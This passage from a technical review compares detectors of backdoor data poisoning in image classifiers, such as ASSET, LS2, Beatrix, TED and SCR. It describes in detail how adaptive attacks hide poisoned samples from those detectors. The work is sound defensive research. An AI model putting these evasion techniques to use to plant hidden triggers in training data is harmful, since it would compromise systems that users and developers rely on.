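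3. Select the images whose scores are clear outliers within the batch, and raise the main detector's loss on those images only.

After training, the defender sets aside the half of the dataset with the highest loss, fits a normal distribution to the other half, and flags every example that is extremely unlikely under it. The defender doesn't need to know how much poison there is, as long as it is less than half of the data.

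The inner loop makes the detector depend partly on a post-hoc signature again, because it uses the outputs of a network trained in the standard way. Pan and colleagues admit that this signal is imperfect and use it only to raise the share of poisoned images in each batch. An attack that suppresses separation should make the inner loop less precise. If the loop picked mostly clean images, the detector would be little better than the simple two-step version.

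They compared ASSET with seven other detectors, including confusion training, in 56 attack settings. These covered ordinary training, self-supervised training on unlabelled images, and transfer learning, in which the defender continues training an existing network on new data. They report that only ASSET detected poison reliably in all 56. Its average detection rate was higher than that of the best earlier method by 69.3% in self-supervised training and by 33.2% in transfer learning. These figures are probably percentage points, since no earlier method averaged more than 26% in self-supervised training.

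In ordinary training, the other methods got worse at very low and very high poison rates, such as 0.05% and 20%, and all of them missed one clean-label attack. This attack adds faint, optimised noise to a few training images without changing their labels. Pan and colleagues say that its trigger is strongly entangled with the target class's own features, so confusion training damages the trigger's signal along with the class. Confusion training can work against other clean-label attacks, as Qi and colleagues' detector removed 100% of the poison from two older ones on CIFAR-10.

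Pan and colleagues also found that confusion training depended heavily on the weight it gives the mislabelled images, and that its performance varied with the poison rate. Qi and colleagues found much less variation in their own tests. The main difference between the two teams' tests is probably how much each tuned the method. Pan and colleagues say that confusion training needs at least 2,000 labelled clean images, but the published algorithm works with unlabelled ones and still stopped the attacks when given 250.

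### LS2

*LS2*, by Peng, Yang and colleagues, keeps the older filters and changes only the network that supplies the features. (A different Peng and colleagues wrote *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack*.) The *LS2* preprint is undated but cites work from 2023, so it is from that year or later.

LS2 builds on label smoothing, a common way to stop a network from becoming overconfident. Smoothing takes a share α of the probability from the given label and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the label "cat" becomes 91% cat and 1% each of the other classes.

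Peng and colleagues show that this is the same as adding a term to the ordinary loss:

(α/*K*) · Σₖ (*W_y* − *W_k*) · *f*(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the image's feature vector, *W_y* is the final layer's weight vector for the given label, and *W_k* is the one for class *k*. The term pulls the features of every image in a class in the same direction, with a strength set by α. If α is the same for all images, poisoned and clean images shift together and the gap between them hardly changes, but if α differs between them, they shift by different amounts and the class splits. Peng and colleagues confirmed this by randomly dividing each class in half and giving the halves α = 0.1 and α = 0.7, which split each class into two groups in a plot of the features.

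The defender doesn't know which images are poisoned, so LS2 sets α according to how easily the network learns each image:

1. Train for 10 epochs with α = 0.1 for every image. In each epoch, record the image's margin, which is the score for its given label minus the highest score for any other class.
2. Average each image's margins.
3. Rescale the averages so that the lowest becomes α = 0 and the highest becomes α = 0.2, and train with these values for the remaining 90 epochs.
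4. Extract the features and run an ordinary filter on them.

Relabelled images tend to have low margins because the network still gives a high score to the class they really show. Most payload samples therefore get less smoothing than the clean images around them. LS2 only requires that poisoned and clean data differ in how hard they are to learn, and the difference can go either way. This matters because images in one clean-label attack, which uses a wave pattern as its trigger, had higher margins than clean ones.

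The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 150 payload samples and a variant of ResNet-18. Each cell gives the share of the payload removed and the ASR after retraining.

| Filter | Adaptive-Blend, ordinary training | Adaptive-Blend, LS2 | Adaptive-Patch, ordinary training | Adaptive-Patch, LS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0.7%, 71.8% | 72.7%, 2.7% | 5.3%, 77.4% | 63.3%, 5.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0.0%, 71.5% | 0.0%, 71.2% | 0.7%, 77.2% | 7.3%, 71.3% |
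| SCAn | 11.3%, 70.2% | 72.7%, 5.1% | 6.0%, 74.6% | 54.7%, 13.5% |
| SPECTRE | 2.6%, 71.2% | 82.0%, 2.4% | 4.0%, 77.2% | 80.0%, 2.5% |

Changing the training made three of the four filters effective, but activation clustering still failed, probably because it splits each class into two clusters and 150 images are too few to form one of them. On GTSRB, LS2 with SPECTRE removed 96.8% of Adaptive-Blend's payload and 98.1% of Adaptive-Patch's, and activation clustering removed about 86% of each.

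Many payload samples survived on CIFAR-10 (41 of 150 for Adaptive-Blend with spectral signatures), but the attack success rate still collapsed. The regularisation samples left in the data may explain this, as they may for confusion training.

Peng and colleagues report no false positive rates. However, SPECTRE deletes 225 images from one class, so when it catches 123 payload samples it also deletes 102 clean images, or 0.2% of the clean data. The retrained network's accuracy still fell from 93.8% to 88.6% for Adaptive-Blend, which is more than losing 225 images should cause. Plain SPECTRE also lowered the accuracy, to 90.3%, so part of the drop probably comes from how Peng and colleagues retrained the network.

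With ordinary training, SPECTRE does far worse in Peng and colleagues' tests than in Qi and colleagues' confusion training tests, where it removed 90.2% and 77.8% of the same two attacks' payloads. Peng and colleagues let SPECTRE delete images from only one class, which makes LS2's improvement look larger than it would against the more generous version.

Ordinary label smoothing, which uses the same α for every image, is riskier. It helped SPECTRE against the adaptive attacks, but it cut SPECTRE's removal rate from 100% to 2.6% against the wave-pattern attack and from 83.3% to 18.6% against an attack that hides its trigger in low image frequencies. With LS2, the rates were 100% and 84.6%.

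### An attack aimed at LS2

LS2 needs poisoned and clean images to have different margins. To challenge this, Peng and colleagues based Adap-SIG on the wave-pattern attack, whose poisoned images have margins relatively close to those of clean ones. The attacker adds the pattern only to images that already belong to the target class. As in Adaptive-Blend, each poisoned training image gets a random part of the trigger, while test images get all of it. The table gives the results for SPECTRE on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images.

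| Share of the trigger in training | ASR without defence | Removed, ordinary training | Removed, LS2 | ASR after filtering with LS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 78.2% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 0.2% |
| 62.5% | 63.4% | 74.0% | 79.3% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 41.7% | 46.7% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| 37.5% | 29.1% | 28.7% | 48.7% | 13.5% |

The attack evades detection better as the training trigger gets sparser, but it becomes much less effective. Peng and colleagues count an attack as successful if the ASR stays above 10%, and by that measure the attacks in the last two rows succeed. With half of the trigger, raising the poison rate to 1% increased the undefended ASR to 83.7%, but SPECTRE with LS2 then removed 97.2% of the poison and left an ASR of 4.7%.

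LS2 improved SPECTRE's removal rate by at most 20 percentage points in these tests, compared with more than 75 against Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, so Adap-SIG weakens the signal that LS2 uses. However, Adap-SIG contains no regularisation samples, the component that contributed most to hiding Adaptive-Blend's payload from SPECTRE, so a harder test of LS2 is possible.

### What each detector needs

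| | Confusion training | ASSET | LS2 with SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images for CIFAR-10 | 2,000 by default, 250 with many more false positives | 1,000 | none |
| Labels on the suspect data | needed | not needed | needed |
| Number of poisoned images | not needed | not needed | needed by the filter |
| Computing | about two ordinary training runs | one ordinary run, plus a detector with an inner loop for every batch | about one ordinary run |
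| Known or likely weak points | some network designs, triggers entangled with the target class | a weak signal in the ordinary network | poison that the network learns at the same speed as clean data |

Confusion training and ASSET work only if the defender's clean images contain no poison. If a few of them carried the trigger, confusion training would give them random labels, weakening the rule it tries to preserve, and ASSET would both raise and lower the loss on triggered images. A defender with no images known to be clean would have to use LS2, which requires an estimate of how much poison there is.

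All three detectors require the defender to have the suspect data and train on it. So they do not help a customer who buys a finished model from an attacker, as in Tan and Shokri's attacks, where the attacker controls training, unless the seller also provides the training set.

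## Detectors that compare feature correlations or several layers, 2022 to 2025

Confusion training, ASSET and LS2 change how the defender trains the first network. Another group of detectors keeps the trained network as it is and takes more measurements from it. Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE use one vector per image, and they work best when the average vectors of poisoned and clean images differ. An attack can shrink that difference but leave others, such as differences in how features vary together or in how an image's activations change from one layer to the next.

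### Beatrix and Gram matrices

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses correlations between features. A layer in an image network computes a grid of values for each feature, with one value per image position. Many networks, including ResNets, average each grid into a single number just before the final layer, and most dataset filters examine these averages.

Let *v* be a table with one row for each of the layer's *n* features and one column for each of the *m* positions. The Gram matrix multiplies every pair of rows position by position and adds up the products:

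*G* = *v vᵀ*, so that *G_ij* = Σₖ *v_ik* · *v_jk*

Suppose an image has two features, A and B, each measured at two positions. In a clean image, both features have the values 1 and 3. In a triggered image, A still has the values 1 and 3, but B has 3 and 1. Both features average 2 in both images, so a filter that uses only the averages can't tell the images apart. The Gram entry for A with B does differ, because it is 1·1 + 3·3 = 10 in the clean image and 1·3 + 3·1 = 6 in the triggered one.

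The same holds for groups of images. If feature vectors have average μ and covariance *S*, the expected Gram matrix is μμᵀ + *S*. Two groups with the same average but different covariances therefore have different expected Gram matrices. Ma and colleagues also use higher orders of the matrix,

*Gᵖ* = (*vᵖ* (*vᵖ*)ᵀ)^(1/p)

which raise every activation to the power *p* first and so give more weight to the strongest ones.

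Beatrix, the detector, then works as follows:

1. Compute the Gram entries of all orders up to *P* for a few clean images of each class. Ma and colleagues used 30 images per class.
2. For each entry and class, find the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from the median. Accept values within 10 MADs of the median.
3. Compute the same entries for a new image and compare them with the ranges for its predicted class. An entry inside its range scores 0, and one outside scores its distance beyond the limit as a fraction of the limit.
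4. Average the scores and flag the image if the result is higher than for, say, 95% of clean images.

In the example, suppose the entry for A with B has a median of 10 and a MAD of 0.2 across the clean images of the class. The accepted range is then 8 to 12, and the triggered image's value of 6 gets a score of (8 − 6)/8 = 0.25.

A layer with 512 features has 131,328 different Gram entries at each order. Thirty images are too few to estimate a covariance matrix for that many entries, so Beatrix checks each entry separately. Unlike SCAn and SPECTRE, it also does not assume that features follow a normal distribution. In a test by Ma and colleagues, about 60% of features did not follow one.

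To find the poisoned class, Beatrix splits the images predicted as each class into two groups by score. It then compares the groups with a version of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance that Xia and colleagues had used as an attack penalty, and flags any class whose result is far above the median across classes.

### Triggers that change with every input

Ma and colleagues built Beatrix to detect attacks in which every image has its own trigger. In their main tests, the attacker trains a generator network, together with the classifier, to make a trigger for each image. A tenth of the training images carry their own trigger and the target label. Another tenth carry a trigger made for a different image and keep their true label, so the classifier learns to respond to a trigger only on the image it was made for. This second group works much like regularisation samples.

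The attack uses a different trigger pattern for each image, so the triggered images have less in common and their average features are closer to those of clean images. On GTSRB, the attack succeeded on 99.7% of triggered images, and the network still correctly classified 96.1% of images carrying a trigger made for another image.

The table gives F1 scores in percent. The first three rows are for finding the target class, and the last three are for screening individual inputs, half of which carried the trigger.

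| Detector | GTSRB, fixed trigger | GTSRB, changing trigger | CIFAR-10, fixed trigger | CIFAR-10, changing trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, classes | 92.5 | 11.1 | 79.1 | 42.1 |
| SCAn, classes | 96.2 | 36.9 | 91.4 | 47.1 |
| Beatrix, classes | 96.8 | 91.1 | 92.7 | 90.9 |
| STRIP, inputs | 91.9 | 29.7 | 91.7 | 28.3 |
| SCAn, inputs | 91.4 | 75.3 | 93.5 | 33.0 |
| Beatrix, inputs | 98.1 | 99.8 | 97.2 | 97.2 |

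Activation clustering's fall from 92.5% to 11.1% comes mostly from false alarms. Ma and colleagues trained 43 networks on GTSRB, one for each target class, so only 43 of the 1,849 classes they tested were poisoned. Activation clustering found 32 of them but flagged about 530 classes in total. Its precision, the share of flagged classes that were poisoned, was 6.0%, down from 88.8% with fixed triggers. Beatrix found 41 of the 43 with a precision of 87.2%.

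Ma and colleagues describe an attacker who poisons the data but has no direct access to the model. The attack they test doesn't fit that description, because its trigger generator is trained alongside the classifier. The results therefore apply most directly to a customer who screens inputs to an untrusted supplier's model, and less to a defender who filters a dataset before training.

Beatrix identified the poisoned class with only eight clean images per class, and it tolerated up to five triggered images among the 30 supposedly clean ones. Once the defender had computed the accepted ranges, Beatrix with orders up to 4 took about 35 microseconds per image, compared with 0.04 seconds for STRIP and 13.6 seconds for SCAn.

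Beatrix worked less well on text than on images. When Ma and colleagues allowed 5% of clean inputs to be flagged, it caught 99.99% of traffic signs with a fake reflection as the trigger, but only 89.8% of texts in which the attacker had replaced characters with lookalikes and 75.2% of texts with a generated sentence added at the end.

The main Beatrix experiments do not include a source-specific trigger. In later tests by Yuan and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, Beatrix caught 3% to 76% of the payload from TaCT, a source-specific attack, so a detector built for input-specific triggers does not automatically handle source-specific ones.

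### An attack aimed at the Gram matrices

An attacker who controls training can add a penalty for whatever a detector measures. Ma and colleagues tested this attack on their own detector. Their penalty, weighted by λ in the training loss, was the squared distance between the Gram matrices of triggered images and those of clean target-class images, summed over the first four orders. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10.

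| λ | Clean accuracy | ASR | Caught, 5% of clean images flagged | Caught, 1% of clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92.7% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 87.2% |
| 0.1 | 91.8% | 96.2% | 94.3% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.8% | 94.6% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| 1 | 69.5% | 85.1% | 40.5% | 14.0% |

Ma and colleagues stress the last row, where the attack defeats Beatrix but ruins the classifier. The row above it, at λ = 0.5, is more worrying for a defender. Clean accuracy there is only about four points below the 93.9% that the same attack reaches without the penalty, and nearly half of the triggered images get past the stricter setting. The attack did much worse on GTSRB, where Beatrix still caught 93.6% at that setting.

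The penalty is also imprecise, because it averages the squared distance over pairs of one triggered and one clean image. This average equals the squared distance between the two groups' mean Gram matrices plus the variance inside each group. The network can therefore lower the penalty by giving all images of the target class similar Gram matrices at that layer, which the attacker doesn't need and which probably reduces accuracy. Xia and colleagues matched whole distributions of features with MMD, and their average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only half a point. Nobody in this comparison tried the same with Gram matrices, so an attacker could probably do better than the table shows.

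### Ranking neighbours layer by layer

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, combined the two ideas that had troubled earlier detectors. Their attack, SSDT, has a source-specific trigger that also changes with every image. The attacker controls the whole of training and uses four kinds of training image:

- clean images with their true labels
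- images from the chosen source class with their own triggers and the target label
- images from other classes with triggers and their true labels
- images with a trigger made for a different image, also with their true labels

Mo and colleagues report that no existing detector, including SCAn and Beatrix, could separate the triggered images from clean ones. They argue that all of these detectors assume the two kinds of image are separated by some distance measure in some feature space, and that an attacker with enough control can make this assumption false.

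Their own detector, topological evolution dynamics (TED), doesn't measure how far apart images are. It records whose neighbourhood an image is in at every layer. The defender has the model and some clean, labelled images, and proceeds like this:

1. Run the clean images through the network and store their activations at each layer.
2. Run the new input through the network and note its predicted class *c*.
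3. At each layer, sort the clean images by their distance from the input. The input's rank at that layer is the position of the first clean image that belongs to class *c*.
4. Put the ranks in a sequence, *R* = [*R₁*, *R₂*, …, *R_L*], where *L* is the number of layers.
5. Compare the sequence with those of clean images and flag the input if it is an outlier.

The last step uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation among the clean sequences. If the columns of *U* are these patterns, the part of a sequence that they fail to reproduce is

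*e* = ‖*R* − *U Uᵀ R*‖²

and the defender flags an input when *e* is above a threshold set on clean images.

As an invented example, take five layers and a clean set of ten images from each of ten classes. For a clean image of a ship, the nearest ship in the set might rank 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 among its neighbours across the five layers. For a triggered cat that the network classifies as a ship, the ranks might be 24, 31, 18, 4, 1, because its neighbours in the early layers are cats and other animals, and it gets close to the ships only near the end. Both images finish at rank 1, so the last layer's rank alone doesn't distinguish them.

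Ranks have an advantage over distances because they depend only on order. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by ten changes no ranks, so the defender can compare layers whose activations differ greatly in scale.

Regularisation samples alone give poor protection against TED. In SSDT and TaCT, these samples teach the network to respond to the trigger only when it also recognises the source class. A triggered image from that class therefore has to look like its true class through much of the network before it switches to the target. Preserving the image's real content hides the poison in the final layers, but TED detects that content in earlier layers.

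### Where the ranks fail

Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch also use regularisation samples, but they take payload samples from every class and put only part of the trigger in each training image. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retested TED on both attacks in *TED++* and found it much weaker. Two of the researchers had also worked on TED.

They attribute the problem to the rank ignoring distance. An input gets the best possible rank whenever its nearest clean neighbour has the predicted class, however far away that neighbour is. Suppose clean ships lie within 5 units of one another at some layer, and a triggered cat classified as a ship is 50 units from the nearest ship and 51 from the nearest image of any other class. Its rank is 1, the same as a real ship's. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, distances to near and far points also become more alike, so small chance differences decide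 which class comes first. This happens more often when the defender has fewer clean images.

Le and colleagues plotted the activations of a ResNet-18 at four depths to show this. The triggered images began among the clean ones, drifted away, reached a stage where most lay outside the clean region but still had the best rank, and finally merged with the clean images again. The plotted network had a different backdoor, a Trojan attack, so the plot supports the explanation for the adaptive attacks only indirectly.

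The design of the two attacks suggests a second reason. With SSDT, the network must recognise one particular class before it can apply the backdoor rule. Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch are meant to work on any class, and their test images carry the stronger, complete trigger. A test image's features can therefore start moving towards the target class early and in small steps, rather than staying with the true class until a late layer. This would make the image's ranks resemble those of a slightly unusual clean image.

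Their detector, TED++, adds a distance check to the ranking. At each layer, it estimates how widely clean images of a class spread, using distances among a few neighbouring clean images. If the input is farther than this estimate from its nearest clean image of the predicted class, TED++ replaces its rank with the worst possible rank, which is the size of the clean set. The other ranks and the PCA step are unchanged. The triggered cat at 50 units would go from the best rank to the worst.

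The table compares the two detectors when the defender has 20 or 5 clean images per class. Each score is an area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that the detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset and attack | TED, 20 | TED++, 20 | TED, 5 | TED++, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SSDT | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.998 |
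| CIFAR-10, TaCT | 0.743 | 1.000 | 0.686 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Patch | 0.836 | 0.993 | 0.864 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend | 0.760 | 0.998 | 0.623 | 0.931 |
| GTSRB, SSDT | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| GTSRB, TaCT | 0.933 | 0.964 | 0.844 | 0.917 |
| GTSRB, Adaptive-Patch | 0.935 | 0.984 | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| GTSRB, Adaptive-Blend | 0.898 | 0.996 | 0.740 | 0.969 |

TED's results against the adaptive attacks are mixed. It does badly against Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10, with an F1 score of 0.037 when it has five clean images per class, but fairly well against both adaptive attacks on GTSRB when it has 20. The TaCT result also does not fit a simple division between attacks that use only regularisation samples and attacks that add partial triggers. TED separated SSDT almost perfectly but scored only 0.743 against TaCT on CIFAR-10, even though SSDT is supposed to be the harder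 of the two.

TED++ scored at least as high as TED in every row except SSDT on GTSRB. It did worse than TED against some simpler attacks when clean images were scarce. With five clean images per class on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.921 against the plain blended trigger, while TED scored 0.992. Its average over nine attacks was still much higher, at 0.967 compared with 0.830 for TED. The paper also lists an average F1 of 0.958 for this setting, but the nine F1 scores it gives average 0.921.

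STRIP, an older method, detected Adaptive-Blend in these tests, scoring 0.910 on CIFAR-10 and 0.939 on GTSRB. It had caught almost nothing from the attack's first version. The difference is probably because the final version uses the complete trigger at test time.

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, TED++ had a smaller advantage over TED for SSDT (0.792 against 0.756) and a large one for Adaptive-Patch (0.960 against 0.585). TED++ needs at least two clean images from each class. If a class is missing, it uses the most likely class that is present. With 40% of the classes missing, its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.967 to 0.880.

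All of these scores are for inputs to a trained model. The poisoned training images carry only part of the trigger, so a defender running TED++ on the training data would have to find a fainter pattern than the one it detected here.

### Attacks with several target classes

*TED-LaST* (2025) begins by sorting the methods that make adaptive attacks hard to detect into three kinds, which its name abbreviates. "Laundry" refers to regularisation samples. "Slow release" refers to partial triggers, which spread the trigger over many training images. "Target mapping" uses one trigger for several target classes.

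The enhanced attacks combine all three. What they add to Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch is the target mapping, which divides the payload among classes.

The division matters to filters that work class by class. If an attacker spread 150 payload samples over five CIFAR-10 classes, each would receive 30, or about 0.6% of the class instead of 2.9%. By the formula for the largest direction of variance, the poisoned images would then have to lie about 13σ₁ from the clean ones before spectral signatures could pick out the right direction, compared with 5.9σ₁ for a single target. (σ₁ is the standard deviation of the clean features along their widest direction.)

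Attacks with several target classes weaken methods that look for one unusual class among many normal ones. SCAn, for example, failed against a trigger with five target classes. Ma and colleagues found the same problem with Beatrix when an attack poisoned every class. The index that Beatrix uses to compare classes stopped working, though the raw statistics behind it were still higher than for clean classes.

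TED checks one input at a time, so it doesn't need to find the target class, but mapping triggered images to several target classes can still make them harder for it to detect. Triggered images all end in the same neighbourhood when there is a single target. When there are several, each combination of true class and target class has its own route through the network, and there are more ways for a triggered image to resemble a clean one.

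### TED-LaST

TED-LaST keeps the rank sequences but changes how the defender uses them. One change, label-supervised dynamics tracking, adds class labels to the model of normal sequences, because clean images of different classes have different sequences. Cats and dogs stay close to each other until late in a network, so an ordinary cat has poor ranks in the early layers, while a ship may be among other ships almost from the start. A model that ignored the label would have to accept the cat's sequence for every class, so a triggered image classified as "ship" could pass with that sequence. A model that uses the label treats the sequence as abnormal for a ship.

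The other change, adaptive layer emphasis, gives more weight to the layers that carry useful information. TED's error adds up contributions from every layer, including those where triggered and clean images look the same. Suppose a network has 18 layers, and each contributes an error with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.4 for clean images. The total then averages 18 with a standard deviation of 6. If the backdoor adds 4 to the error in each of two layers, the total rises by 8, which is only 1.3 standard deviations and easy to miss. Over those two layers alone, the same rise is four standard deviations.

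Weighting the layers helps only if the weights favour the layers that a particular attack disturbs. An attack that moves its activity to layers with low weights would become harder to detect.

*TED-LaST* claims a precision above 90% and an F1 score above 85% against the adaptive attacks. The tests used 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean inputs for each attack, and the threshold allowed about 5% of clean inputs to be flagged. The precision figure is less impressive than it looks, because with about 50 false alarms a detector reaches 90% precision once it catches 450 of the 1,000 triggered inputs. The F1 score is stricter, since reaching 85% requires catching about 780.

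Precision also depends on how common triggered inputs are. If they made up 1% of the inputs instead of half, a detector that caught 78% of them and flagged 5% of clean inputs would have a precision of about 14%, so about six out of seven alarms would be false. This could be acceptable if a person checks the flagged inputs, but a system that rejects them automatically would turn away one clean input in 20.

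TED-LaST's advantage over the original TED is also smaller on some datasets than the general claim suggests. In the same paper, TED had an F1 score of 95.4% against Adaptive-Blend on GTSRB, which left TED-LaST little room for improvement. This agrees with the tests by Le and colleagues, in which TED performed much better on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10.

Part of the reason may be the amount of clean data. In the TED-LaST tests, the defender had 200 clean images per class, ten times the most that Le and colleagues allowed. On CIFAR-10 that is 2,000 images, the same number that confusion training uses by default. On GTSRB it is 8,600, more than a fifth the size of the training set. Someone who buys a finished model because they lack data may not have that many trusted images. The two follow-ups to TED therefore suit different defenders, and their scores aren't directly comparable.

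### Using every layer to filter a training set

*FLARE* (2024) uses several layers to filter poisoned images out of a dataset. It observes that poisoned and clean images may separate in different layers for different attacks, so a filter that examines only the last hidden layer can miss the poisoned ones. This is clearest in all-to-all attacks and in untargeted attacks, which have no fixed target. Xia and colleagues had found a similar problem from the attacker's side, where matching features only at the last hidden layer left triggered images easy to detect at an earlier one.

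FLARE combines unusual activations from all hidden layers into one representation for each training image. It then chooses the subspace that best divides the data, splits the whole dataset into two clusters and uses the stability of each cluster to decide which one is poisoned. Activation clustering splits each class separately, so an attack that spreads its poisoned images over all classes leaves few in each. Splitting the whole dataset groups these images together if they have something in common across classes.

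### Influence on the parameters

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense*, describe each training example by its effect on the network's parameters instead of its activations, and look for poisoned examples in this "influence space".

The standard estimate of this effect is the influence function. Removing a training example *z* from a dataset of *n* examples changes the trained parameters θ by approximately

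(1/*n*) · *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, θ)

where ∇ℓ(*z*, θ) is the gradient of the loss on *z*, meaning the direction and strength with which *z* pushes each parameter, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over the training set, which describes how easily the parameters give way in each direction. For a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters, *H* would have about 125 trillion entries, so practical methods have to approximate it.

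There are reasons to expect more separation here than in the features. For the weights of the final layer, the gradient is

(*p* − *y*) · *f*(*x*)ᵀ

where *f*(*x*) is the image's feature vector, *p* is the vector of predicted probabilities and *y* is 1 for the given label and 0 elsewhere. The influence of an example thus depends on its features and also on how badly the network fits it. Regularisation samples make payload samples hard to fit. Two images of the target class with similar features could then still have different gradients, if the network is sure about the clean one and unsure about the payload sample.

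This advantage would shrink if the network trained long enough to memorise every example, since *p* would then be close to *y* for all of them. Gradients for earlier layers can also help, because they depend on those layers' activations, where an attack designed around the final features may have left a difference.

Liu and colleagues report that the silhouette score was 122% higher on average in influence space than in feature space. They applied existing filters and some simple statistics to the influence vectors. Across three datasets, the average attack success rate after filtering was 3.8%, compared with 47.2% when the filters used features.

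They cite recent attacks that break the separation of features as the reason for the method, and they test it on "eight representative backdoor attacks". The abstract doesn't name the eight, so the averages can't show whether influence vectors expose Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch.

If all eight attacks count equally, the method cannot have left any single attack with an ASR above 30% across the three datasets, because that alone would bring the average to 3.8%. The gain in separation is harder to apply to a particular attack. If Adaptive-Blend's silhouette score of 0.107 rose by 122%, it would reach 0.24, a little below the 0.261 of the plain blended attack, which evaded activation clustering and SCAn but not SPECTRE.

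## Tests of later defences against the adaptive attacks

Most of the good results for newer detectors come from the teams that built them. Two 2026 papers test several of these detectors on Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch. Their results for rival methods are independent, but each paper also proposes its own detector, so its researchers have an interest in showing that theirs does better.

### Dataset filters on Adaptive-Blend

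Yang and colleagues, who built SCR, tested nine detectors on three datasets, averaged ten runs for each result, and gave 30 clean images per class to every method that needs them. The table lists their Adaptive-Blend tests alongside two by Qi and colleagues. The last two columns show the share of payload samples that each filter removed.

| Test | Payload samples | Regularisation samples (η) | Poison in target class | Clean images | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
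|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 150 | 150 (1/2) | 2.9% | none | 6.9% | not tested |
| Qi and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 150 | 300 as listed (2/3) | 2.9% | 2,000 | 90.2% | 96.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 500 | 500 (1/2) | 9% | 300 | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 500 | 500 (1/2) | 50% | 3,000 | 17.2% | 98.6% |
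| Yang and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 300 | 300 (1/2) | 38% | 6,000 | 56.0% | 85.0% |

The attacks in the five rows share a name but are quite different. Yang and colleagues probably used more payload samples because they kept only attacks with a success rate above 80%, and the original attack, with 150 payload samples, reached 76.5%. A larger payload should help the filters, since Qi and colleagues found both adaptive attacks much easier to detect with 1,000 samples.

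SPECTRE's three CIFAR-10 results differ mainly because the tests used different networks and gave the defence different amounts of help. It had to find the target class itself in the first row, could delete images from five classes in the second, and was given both the target class and the number of poisoned images in the third.

SPECTRE still failed on CIFAR-100 with the same help. Each class there has only 500 images, so 500 payload samples make up half of the target class. The published rates imply that SPECTRE deleted about 500 images, 86 payload samples and 414 clean ones. Deleting 500 at random would have caught about 250 payload samples. SPECTRE had therefore ranked the clean images as the outliers, which can happen because its robust estimates assume that poison is a small minority.

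Confusion training's 0% on CIFAR-10 is harder to explain. It removed every payload sample of a plain blended attack of the same size, so neither the payload nor the network can be the whole cause. The defender had only 300 clean images, but Qi and colleagues' version removed 92.7% of Adaptive-Blend's payload with 250. A rate of exactly zero over ten runs suggests that the method either never flagged the target class or no longer fitted any payload sample. It also failed on CIFAR-100, where it found none of the poison from three ordinary attacks despite having 3,000 clean images. Pan and colleagues had found it sensitive to its settings.

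Yang and colleagues' results for the remaining detectors show how much of the difficulty comes from the adaptive design. Each cell gives the share of payload samples removed, then the share of clean images removed. The plain attack uses the same 500 payload samples on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Plain blended, CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Blend, CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Blend, CIFAR-100 | Adaptive-Blend, Tiny ImageNet |
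|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beatrix | 96.2%, 4.7% | 40.8%, 3.7% | 13.6%, 3.8% | 7.0%, 5.3% |
| Beatrix with modified training | 72.8%, 5.0% | 64.0%, 5.0% | 78.6%, 5.1% | 29.3%, 5.0% |
| FLARE | 97.8%, 0.0% | 1.0%, 9.9% | 0.2%, 1.0% | 0.0%, 0.5% |
| PSBD | 91.8%, 21.3% | 90.4%, 21.5% | 9.6%, 1.2% | 3.0%, 3.6% |
| AGPD | 97.8%, 0.0% | 97.0%, 0.2% | 94.2%, 1.1% | 97.7%, 33.4% |
| SCR | 100%, 1.1% | 98.6%, 3.6% | 99.8%, 0.6% | 98.7%, 0.3% |

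SCAn caught 96.4% of the plain attack's payload but failed to identify Adaptive-Blend's target class on all three datasets. Beatrix and FLARE also lost most of their detection power. A modified version of Beatrix trains the network with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It found more of the adaptive poison than the original Beatrix on every dataset, but did worse on the plain attack.

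AGPD, a detector by Yuan and colleagues that compares the directions of the gradients training examples produce, is the clearest example of a method that still worked when another team tested it. Its weakness was on Tiny ImageNet, where it also deleted a third of the clean images. PSBD, which measures how predictions shift when the network randomly drops some of its activations, worked on CIFAR-10 only by deleting more than a fifth of the clean data.

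SCR's own results need a separate check by another team, but its method differs usefully from the older filters. It proceeds as follows:

1. Approximate each training image's features by a weighted average of clean images with the same label, choosing the weights separately for each image.
2. Subtract this average from the image's features, which leaves a residual.
3. In each class, look for a group of residuals that share a common shift, and flag the class if its shift is far larger than those of the other classes.
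4. In flagged classes, delete images whose residuals lie unusually far along the shift, using the clean images to set the limit.

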